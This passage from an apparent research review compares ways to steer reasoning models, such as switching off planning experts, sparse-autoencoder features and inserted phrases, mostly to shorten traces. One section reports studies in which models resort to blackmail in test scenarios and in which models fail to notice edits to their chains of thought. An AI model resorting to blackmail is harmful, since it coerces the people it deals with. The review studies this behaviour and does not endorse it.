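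| GPQA Diamond | Experts off | −0.5 (−21.2%) | −0.3 (−19.8%) | +1.5 (−23.9%) | +0.5 (−37.6%) |
| AICrypto | Prompt | −0.7 (−18.6%) | +0.6 (−12.1%) | +0.7 (−36.0%) | 0.0 (−19.5%) |
| AICrypto | Experts off | +2.2 (−44.9%) | +1.0 (−30.0%) | +0.5 (−63.3%) | +0.5 (−56.0%) |

Suppressing the planning experts cut token use by a median of 30.4% and at most 63.3%, and accuracy never fell by more than half a point. The brevity prompt cut token use by a median of about 15%. Suppression saved more tokens than the prompt in all 16 settings and matched or beat its accuracy in 14.

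The edit's lead over the prompt varies widely. On MATH500, it was only three to six percentage points for three of the models, close to the gap of about six points that Vitenko's results suggest for VERS. On AIME, the edit saved 24% on average and the prompt 7%, and the prompt also lowered accuracy by an average of four points. The edit's accuracy gains of two to three points on AIME could be chance, since 3.3 points is eight answers out of 240.

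As a control, Wang and colleagues switched off the same number of randomly chosen experts. Output became longer in 14 of the 16 settings, and accuracy often dropped. The control is imperfect because the router uses behaviour-associated experts more than average, so removing them disturbs the model more than removing random ones. But a larger random disturbance would be more likely to lengthen the output further than to cut it by a third. The savings therefore seem to depend on which experts the program switches off.

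### One wording against a tuned edit

The prompt instructs the model to "keep the reasoning concise and efficient", to move on from well-established steps without checking them repeatedly, and to commit to an answer once it is confident. But it ends with "Accuracy comes first: concision should never come at the expense of completeness." That last sentence could lead a model that already checks too much to keep checking.

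Wang and colleagues used development questions to choose which experts to switch off, and how many. They don't describe a similar search for the prompt, and they used the same wording for all models and benchmarks. Wording can make a large difference, since one of Vitenko's two concision prompts saved about five times as much as the other. Some of the edit's lead over the prompt may therefore come from the search.

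A better-worded prompt could plausibly close the gap on MATH500 for three of the models. Closing it on AIME would be harder, because the prompt would have to both save more tokens and lose less accuracy. The search also can't have fitted the edit closely to every benchmark, since the development questions for AICrypto were mathematics problems and the edit still saved more on AICrypto than on any other benchmark.

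A stronger prompt was available for GPT-OSS-120B. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company trained the model to adjust the length of its reasoning to a line such as "Reasoning: low" in the system prompt. Wang and colleagues report no comparison between their edit and these levels. Accuracy falls sharply at lower levels, from 92.5% on AIME 2025 at high to 80.0% at medium and 50.4% at low. Switching off planning experts seems to reduce accuracy much less, but going down a level may also shorten the reasoning by far more than the edit's 31%. Only a comparison at equal token counts would show which is better.

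Prompts came closer to matching expert steering in an earlier experiment. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Two Experts Are All You Need for Steering Thinking*, looked for experts in DeepSeek-R1 that tend to be active at the start-of-thinking token and multiplied the weights of two of them by 64, more to improve answers than to shorten them. The unmodified model solved 41 of 60 questions from AIME 2024 and 2025. It solved 45 with the better of two prompts, 46 with a constraint on words such as "Alternatively", and 47 with the edit. The edit's one-question lead over the word constraint came from AIME 2024, which the experimenters had also used to choose the multiplier and the number of experts.

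*Routes of Reasoning* gives good evidence that switching off planning experts beats one plausible prompt. It doesn't test a word ban, logit penalty, steering vector or early exit, so it doesn't show how switching off experts ranks against those methods.

### Why planning and not reflection

On the development questions, the best results always came from suppressing planning experts. This is surprising, because the repeated checks look like too much reflection. On 100 MATH500 problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B, switching off 200 planning experts (about 3% of the model's experts) cut tokens by 22%. Switching off reflection experts lengthened the output by 5%, and switching off execution experts lengthened it by 52%. A stronger edit to the execution experts lowered accuracy to 40%.

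One problem shows what happens inside the traces. It asks how many battalions of four upper-class and eight lower-class soldiers one can form from five and ten. The answer is 5 × 45 = 225, and the model found it in every row of this table:

| Experts off | Tokens | Rounds of re-checking | Reflection sentences | Planning sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,494 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 200 planning | 1,076 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
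| 100 reflection | 1,579 | 4 | 3 | 15 |
| 100 restatement | 1,866 | 5 | 7 | 15 |
| 30 execution | 1,758 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

With reflection experts off, the model expressed fewer doubts but went through just as many rounds of checking and derived 45 two more times. Each round begins with a plan, such as "Let me check again" or "Alternatively, let me compute it directly", and the edit had left planning intact. With planning experts off, the model still wrote "Wait" after reaching 225, but it resolved the doubt in a few sentences by quoting its earlier results. Each row is a single response, so the exact counts mean little. The planning edit also removed twice as many experts as the reflection edit, but the reflection edit lengthened traces, so removing more reflection experts would not obviously shorten them.

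This finding seems to contradict the evidence that reflection vectors shorten traces, but much of the conflict probably comes from the labels. ReflCtrl and SEAL both target steps that open with "Alternatively", whereas GPT-5.5 was told to label a sentence as planning if it announces what to do next. The earlier vectors therefore probably suppress many sentences that GPT-5.5 would label as planning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between labels is blurred when a sentence both voices a doubt and proposes a check, and they don't report having people verify the labels.

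To see what the model does instead of checking again, they took 314 points in Qwen3.6's traces where a new stage was about to begin after the first answer. From just before each point, they generated about 170 tokens twice with the same random seed, once normally and once with the planning experts off. They then used keywords to sort the first plan in each continuation:

| Planning experts | Plan to wrap up | Plan to try a new angle | Thinking ends within the passage |
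|---|---|---|---|
| On | 23 | 23 | 5% |
| Off throughout | 68 | 11 | 17% |
| Off briefly, then on | 43 | 21 | 6% |

So the model still plans, but it more often plans to finish. Keyword matching classified only 46 of the 314 normal continuations and 79 of those with the experts off, so the table describes a minority of cases. When the program switched the experts back on after a short stretch, the model ended its thinking barely more often than normal. In one published example, the model committed to its answer while the experts were off, then began the check it had postponed as soon as they were back on.

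### Steering only after the first answer

If planning experts mainly start re-checks, switching them off should matter little before the model has an answer. Wang and colleagues split Qwen3.6's traces on 100 MATH500 problems right after the first answer, which came 8% of the way through the median trace. Switching the experts off only before the split barely changed anything. The model reached its first answer after 422 tokens instead of 441, and the rest of the trace was as long as usual. Switching them off only after the split shortened traces as much as switching them off throughout, and accuracy rose from 84% to 97%.

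Planning may matter more on problems where the answer takes longer to find. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 traces on ten hard MATH problems, looking only at the part before the answer had settled. They resampled each trace 100 times from every sentence and found that planning and backtracking sentences changed the final answer more than calculations did. Suppressing planning on such problems could therefore seriously hurt accuracy. The AIME results show no sign of this so far, although the token savings were smaller than on MATH500 for all four models.

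The jump from 84% to 97% probably doesn't reflect better reasoning, because the same edit raised the same model's MATH500 accuracy by only 0.4 points in the main test. A difference in token limits could explain the jump. The main test allowed 16,384 tokens for thinking and another 4,096 for the answer, whereas the only limit given for the cut experiment is 16,384. If the model was still re-checking its work at that limit, the trace would have ended without a final answer and counted as wrong, even if the model had already found the right answer. Thirteen such traces out of 100 would account for the whole rise.

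Budget forcing could recover those answers as well. It could also end the thinking right after the first answer, which would remove 92% of the median trace. The experiment did not test this, and stopping that early might reduce accuracy. When Vitenko ended a smaller model's thinking after its answer had settled, accuracy fell by about four points.

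## Choosing the next kind of reasoning step: internal features against inserted phrases

Switching off planning experts made Qwen3.6 more likely to wrap up and less likely to try a new angle. Other methods directly try to make a model backtrack, check a result by another method or reread the problem at a chosen point in the trace. Some edit the model's hidden states, while others insert a phrase for it to continue from. Inserting a phrase has the advantage that researchers can write the step they want, such as "Let me try another approach", without first having to find a direction in the hidden states.

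### Finding a feature for each strategy

An ordinary mean-difference vector tends to mix several behaviours, because passages that backtrack often plan and check as well. Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, try to separate them with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

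h ≈ b + Σ zᵢ fᵢ

Each direction fᵢ is called a feature, zᵢ measures how active it is, and b is a constant. The dictionary here has 65,536 features for hidden states of 4,096 numbers, and only 50 features can be active at once. This limit makes each feature more likely to stand for a single thing, but doesn't guarantee it.

Fang and colleagues trained autoencoders on the last layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and Qwen3-8B, and looked for features that produce five reasoning strategies. For each strategy they listed a few typical words, such as "earlier" and "previous" for backtracking. Multiplying a feature by the output matrix gives its effect on every token's logit. They kept a feature if at least two of the ten tokens it raised most were on a strategy's list, which left 143 features for the Llama model and 357 for Qwen. They then steered with these features on 50 AIME responses and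 ranked the features by how often the strategy became more prominent.

To apply a feature, the program adds αf to the hidden state for 512 tokens in a row. The experimenters set α as high as they could without causing repetitive text.

Choosing features by their effect on the output worked much better than choosing those active on strategy words. Of the features from the first stage, 61% in the Llama model and 52% in Qwen could steer a strategy, compared with 33% and 27% of an equal number chosen by activity.

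Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, give a reason to doubt that a feature represents reasoning just because it is active on reasoning text. They chose features that were more active on reasoning than on ordinary text. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, inserting a few associated words into ordinary text also activated 45–90% of these features. They examined 248 of the rest and found none that responded reliably to reasoning itself. A feature can still be useful for steering even if it doesn't represent backtracking itself, so this criticism applies more to the features' labels than to steering with them.

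### Success rates against inserted text

Three language models judged success by comparing each steered continuation with an unsteered one and voting on whether the steered one showed the strategy more clearly. Their verdicts matched those of human annotators 82% of the time.

One competing method raised the logits of the strategy words, another used an ordinary steering vector, and the third inserted a handwritten instruction in the middle of the trace. The third method comes from *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), where the inserted text is a first-person sentence such as "I should ensure the answer does not use any commas". Inserting such sentences made four models follow all of a prompt's instructions 3 to 7 percentage points more often than the prompt alone did, and worked best at the start of the thinking.

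These are the success rates averaged over both models and over questions from AIME and GPQA:

| Strategy | Raised logits | Inserted instruction | Steering vector | Sparse feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the problem | 34% | 63% | 77% | 92% |
| Planning | 64% | 71% | 87% | 91% |
| Backtracking | 35% | 21% | 66% | 77% |
| Verifying in another way | 41% | 21% | 52% | 80% |
| Trying a hypothesis | 52% | 59% | 52% | 66% |

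Inserted text did reasonably well at making the models plan or restate the problem, but it rarely made them backtrack or check a result using another method. The sparse features did well on both groups of behaviors.

However, the experiment's setup favored the features. The program added the feature at every one of 512 tokens but inserted the instruction only once, and the judges' prompt suggested counting how often the strategy appeared. Fang and colleagues also tested dozens of candidate features per strategy but describe no similar search for the wording of the instruction. They did not include a random vector as a control. Any change to a continuation will sometimes add a backtracking step by chance, so it is unknown how often an ineffective method would appear to succeed.

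It is also unclear how much the features' effectiveness depends on access to hidden states. Steering after the last layer adds a nearly fixed bias to the logits, so the first and last columns compare two kinds of logit bias. One raises the logits of a few words, and the other changes logits across the whole vocabulary in a pattern that the experimenters had tested. In a published example, raising the logits of words such as "another" produced "let me check m=another value", and the model went on trying values as before. With the feature, it wrote "Alternatively, maybe I can think of another approach". The feature is clearly the better bias, but once someone has computed it, a program with access only to the logits could apply almost the same one. In Qwen3-8B, features from layers after the 20th gave fairly similar control, so editing somewhat before the last layer did not add much.

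### Effects on accuracy and length

Fang and colleagues then used the features to correct mistakes. They collected wrong responses, appended "wait" to each trace and steered the continuation. A separately trained router chose among 15 features for each problem. On average, this corrected 7 percentage points more of the wrong responses than budget forcing did, and 5 points more than an ordinary steering vector did.

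On MATH500, the Llama model corrected 33% of its wrong responses with the features and 21% with budget forcing. Only 495 of its 4,000 sampled responses were wrong, so the difference would raise overall accuracy by about 1.5 points. Even that gain requires a way to identify the wrong responses, because treating every response would probably spoil some correct ones. Much of the gain might also come from the router, which could also have chosen among phrases to insert.

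Subtracting a feature suppresses its strategy. When the verification feature was subtracted throughout, the Llama model checked results by another method 9 times per AIME 2024 response instead of 13. Its traces became 14% shorter, and accuracy fell from 46.7% to 43.3%, a difference of one question out of 30. This preliminary test covered one feature on one model and did not compare steering with a word ban or prompt. In a separate timing test with Qwen3-8B, steering with a feature made generation take 8.5% longer. At that rate, the overhead would cancel about half of the time saved by the shorter traces.

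### A controller that writes the next phrase

*Agentic Chain-of-Thought Steering for Efficient and Controllable LLM Reasoning* (Xia, Xie and colleagues, 2026) steers reasoning with inserted text alone. Its method, ACTS, pairs the reasoning model with a controller, a second language model with 4 billion parameters. At each paragraph break, the controller reads the latest step and the percentage of the token budget remaining. It picks one of seven strategies (understand, plan, execute, explore, check, summarise or conclude) and writes the opening words of the next step, such as "Wait, let me verify", which the reasoning model then continues.

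The training data came from DeepSeek-R1's traces on mathematics problems. Another model labeled the strategy of each step and extracted its opening phrase, and the controller learned to predict both. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it according to the fraction b of the budget left at the end, which is negative after an overrun:

correct answer: r = 1 + 0.5 min(b, 0)

wrong answer: r = −0.5 |b|

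A correct answer that exceeds the budget by 40% scores 0.8, while a wrong answer that leaves 40% of the budget unused scores −0.2. This discourages the controller from stopping early on hard problems.

The table gives accuracy, with the token count in brackets. The counts for ACTS include the controller's own tokens. BudgetGuidance uses a small predictor to steer each token choice towards finishing on budget.

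| Model | Method | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | No intervention | 92.6% (4,339) | 51.3% (13,031) | 38.9% (8,422) |
| | NoThinking | 78.8% (730) | 25.3% (3,944) | 35.4% (700) |
| | BudgetGuidance | 82.8% (2,294) | 50.7% (11,694) | 36.5% (4,565) |
| | DEER | 77.8% (2,029) | 50.0% (9,411) | 34.9% (3,825) |
| | ACTS | 85.2% (1,866) | 60.0% (8,200) | 46.8% (4,404) |
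| Qwen3-8B | No intervention | 97.2% (5,474) | 76.0% (14,880) | 58.8% (9,654) |
| | NoThinking | 86.0% (1,112) | 30.0% (6,475) | 48.1% (1,628) |
| | BudgetGuidance | 88.0% (1,865) | 44.0% (8,395) | 47.8% (2,308) |
| | DEER | 95.6% (4,941) | 70.0% (11,873) | 57.1% (7,671) |
| | ACTS | 95.2% (3,448) | 73.3% (11,198) | 58.6% (6,615) |

With Qwen3-8B, ACTS used 25–37% fewer tokens on these benchmarks and lost at most 2.7 points. With the 7B model, it lost 7.4 points on MATH500 but made large gains elsewhere. Xia and colleagues chose the budgets from sweeps over the same test questions, and the 60.0% on AIME was the best of five results. At a smaller budget, the model still matched its unmodified accuracy with about half the tokens.

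Weak baselines probably account for much of the GPQA gains. Lin and colleagues measured 46.6% for the same unmodified 7B model, almost exactly its score with ACTS. A 1.5B model rose from 18.2% to 30.1%, but its starting score was below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The unmodified model must often have failed to give a usable answer, and a controller that prompts it to conclude would help with that even if its reasoning did not improve.

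Xia and colleagues did not test budget forcing as Muennighoff and colleagues define it, or measure how often the reasoning model followed the chosen strategy. But the phrases clearly influenced the model, because when the researchers made the controller use random strategies, the 7B model wrote more than 11,000 tokens on AIME at every budget.

The wording of the inserted phrases also mattered. Before reinforcement learning, the controller reached 56.7% on AIME with about 8,700 tokens. Replacing its phrases with the most common phrase for each strategy lowered accuracy to 49.3% at nearly the same length. Fixed phrases did worse at four of the five budgets and tied at the fifth. Tests of a single handwritten instruction, like the one by Fang and colleagues, may therefore underestimate what inserted text can do.

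The controller also works with models it wasn't trained on. It shortened the responses of an 8B Nemotron model by 18–20% on three mathematics benchmarks, and accuracy changed by between −2.5 and +0.6 points. A sparse feature, by contrast, is specific to the model whose hidden states were used to train the autoencoder.

In return, ACTS has to keep a second model, the controller, running all the time. Xia and colleagues estimate that ACTS needs about 74% of the usual computation with the 7B and 8B models, and 99% with the 1.5B model. Their estimate counts only the tokens each model writes. The controller also has to read everything the reasoning model writes, and by a rough count this would cancel out the remaining saving in computation. Reading is much faster than writing, though, because a model can read many tokens at once. On eight GPUs, with four for each model, ACTS generated tokens 1%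 more slowly than Qwen3-8B running alone on all eight. With the 7B model, the slowdown was 11%. Responses should therefore still finish sooner.

### When a model ignores or undoes inserted text

Text that does not fit the trace may have little lasting effect. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied scenarios in which models resort to blackmail or whistleblowing. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or other options into the traces. Some sentences were handwritten or came from other traces. To get the rest, they had the model write several continuations from the same point and kept those with the intended meaning.

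Handwritten and borrowed sentences hardly changed the final decision, while resampled ones changed it far more and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The experimenters inserted both kinds at the same positions, so the advantage probably comes from how well the resampled sentences fit the preceding text. In the blackmail scenario, the model continued its reasoning unchanged after 25% of the handwritten sentences and 11% of the resampled ones. It changed its immediate plan about equally often (65% and 67%), so the new plans that followed handwritten sentences either didn't last or led to blackmail in another way.

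Deleting text has a similar problem, since the model may write the same idea again later. Macar and colleagues found that plans were especially hard to remove this way.

In an informal experiment on three models, covering blackmail and four other behaviours, inserting fixed sentences at random places usually worked better than resampling. The insertions improved results even when the prompt already contained optimised instructions. But resampling in this experiment meant regenerating the text until a listed phrase disappeared, so the model could express the same intention in other words. The program could also insert several sentences per trace, and this repetition may make up for sentences that fit poorly with the surrounding text. In one case, the model returned to its original decision after the first edit and changed it only after the second.

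Models can undo an edit without recognising it as one. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) edited half of the traces they showed to four open models. The models identified edited traces no better than chance without a warning, and only slightly better when warned that the traces might have been edited. When told that someone had inserted an irrelevant step, they found it in 43–90% of cases on a general knowledge test. An inserted phrase is therefore more likely to fail because it doesn't fit the reasoning than because the model detects the edit.

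### A vector and a sentence at the same point

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. They studied the moments when a model states an answer and either stops or goes back to check. In three 32B models, about 87% of traces contained only one distinct answer, but across all traces, the models stated an answer an average of about eight times per trace.

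To build a vector, the experimenters had the model rate its confidence after each stated answer, then subtracted the average hidden state at low ratings from the average at high ones. At points where the model was about to backtrack, they either appended a confident sentence repeating the answer or added the vector to the last token of the existing sentence. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

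| Model | Thinking ends within 128 tokens: sentence | Thinking ends within 128 tokens: vector | Next token starts backtracking: sentence | Next token starts backtracking: vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | +15.9 | +10.5 | −2.7 | −47.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | +27.3 | +15.6 | −13.9 | −70.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +44.2 | +26.2 | −31.0 | −70.8 |

The vector was much better at preventing an immediate "Wait" or "But", while the sentence was better at ending the thinking. With the vector, models apparently often kept thinking without using either word. Part of the sentence's effect came from restating the answer, since a neutral sentence raised the share of endings in Qwen3-32B by 18.2 points. Forcing the end-of-thinking token is simpler than either method if the only goal is to end the thinking.

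The vector was more useful than editing the text for keeping the model thinking after it had settled on an answer. In Qwen3-32B, reversing the vector lowered the share of responses in which the model soon stopped thinking by 27.8 percentage points. Replacing the stated answer with a hedged version lowered that share by 15.8 points, and adding a hedge after the answer lowered it by 4.6.

Cheng and colleagues also applied the vector throughout the response, at a tenth of that strength. Responses became 8–20% shorter, and average accuracy fell by 0.4 to 2.3 points. When they waited 5,000 tokens before steering, they recovered most of the lost accuracy, but responses were only 3–10% shorter. They did not test inserted sentences over whole responses, so these results have no text baseline.

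None of these experiments compared a sparse feature with a phrase written for the context, although the ACTS controller would make this easy to test. The controller could choose a strategy at each paragraph break, and the program could then either insert the controller's phrase or add the matching feature for the next few tokens. Measuring how often the model followed the strategy, along with accuracy and token count, would separate the benefit of choosing a good strategy from the benefit of editing hidden states.
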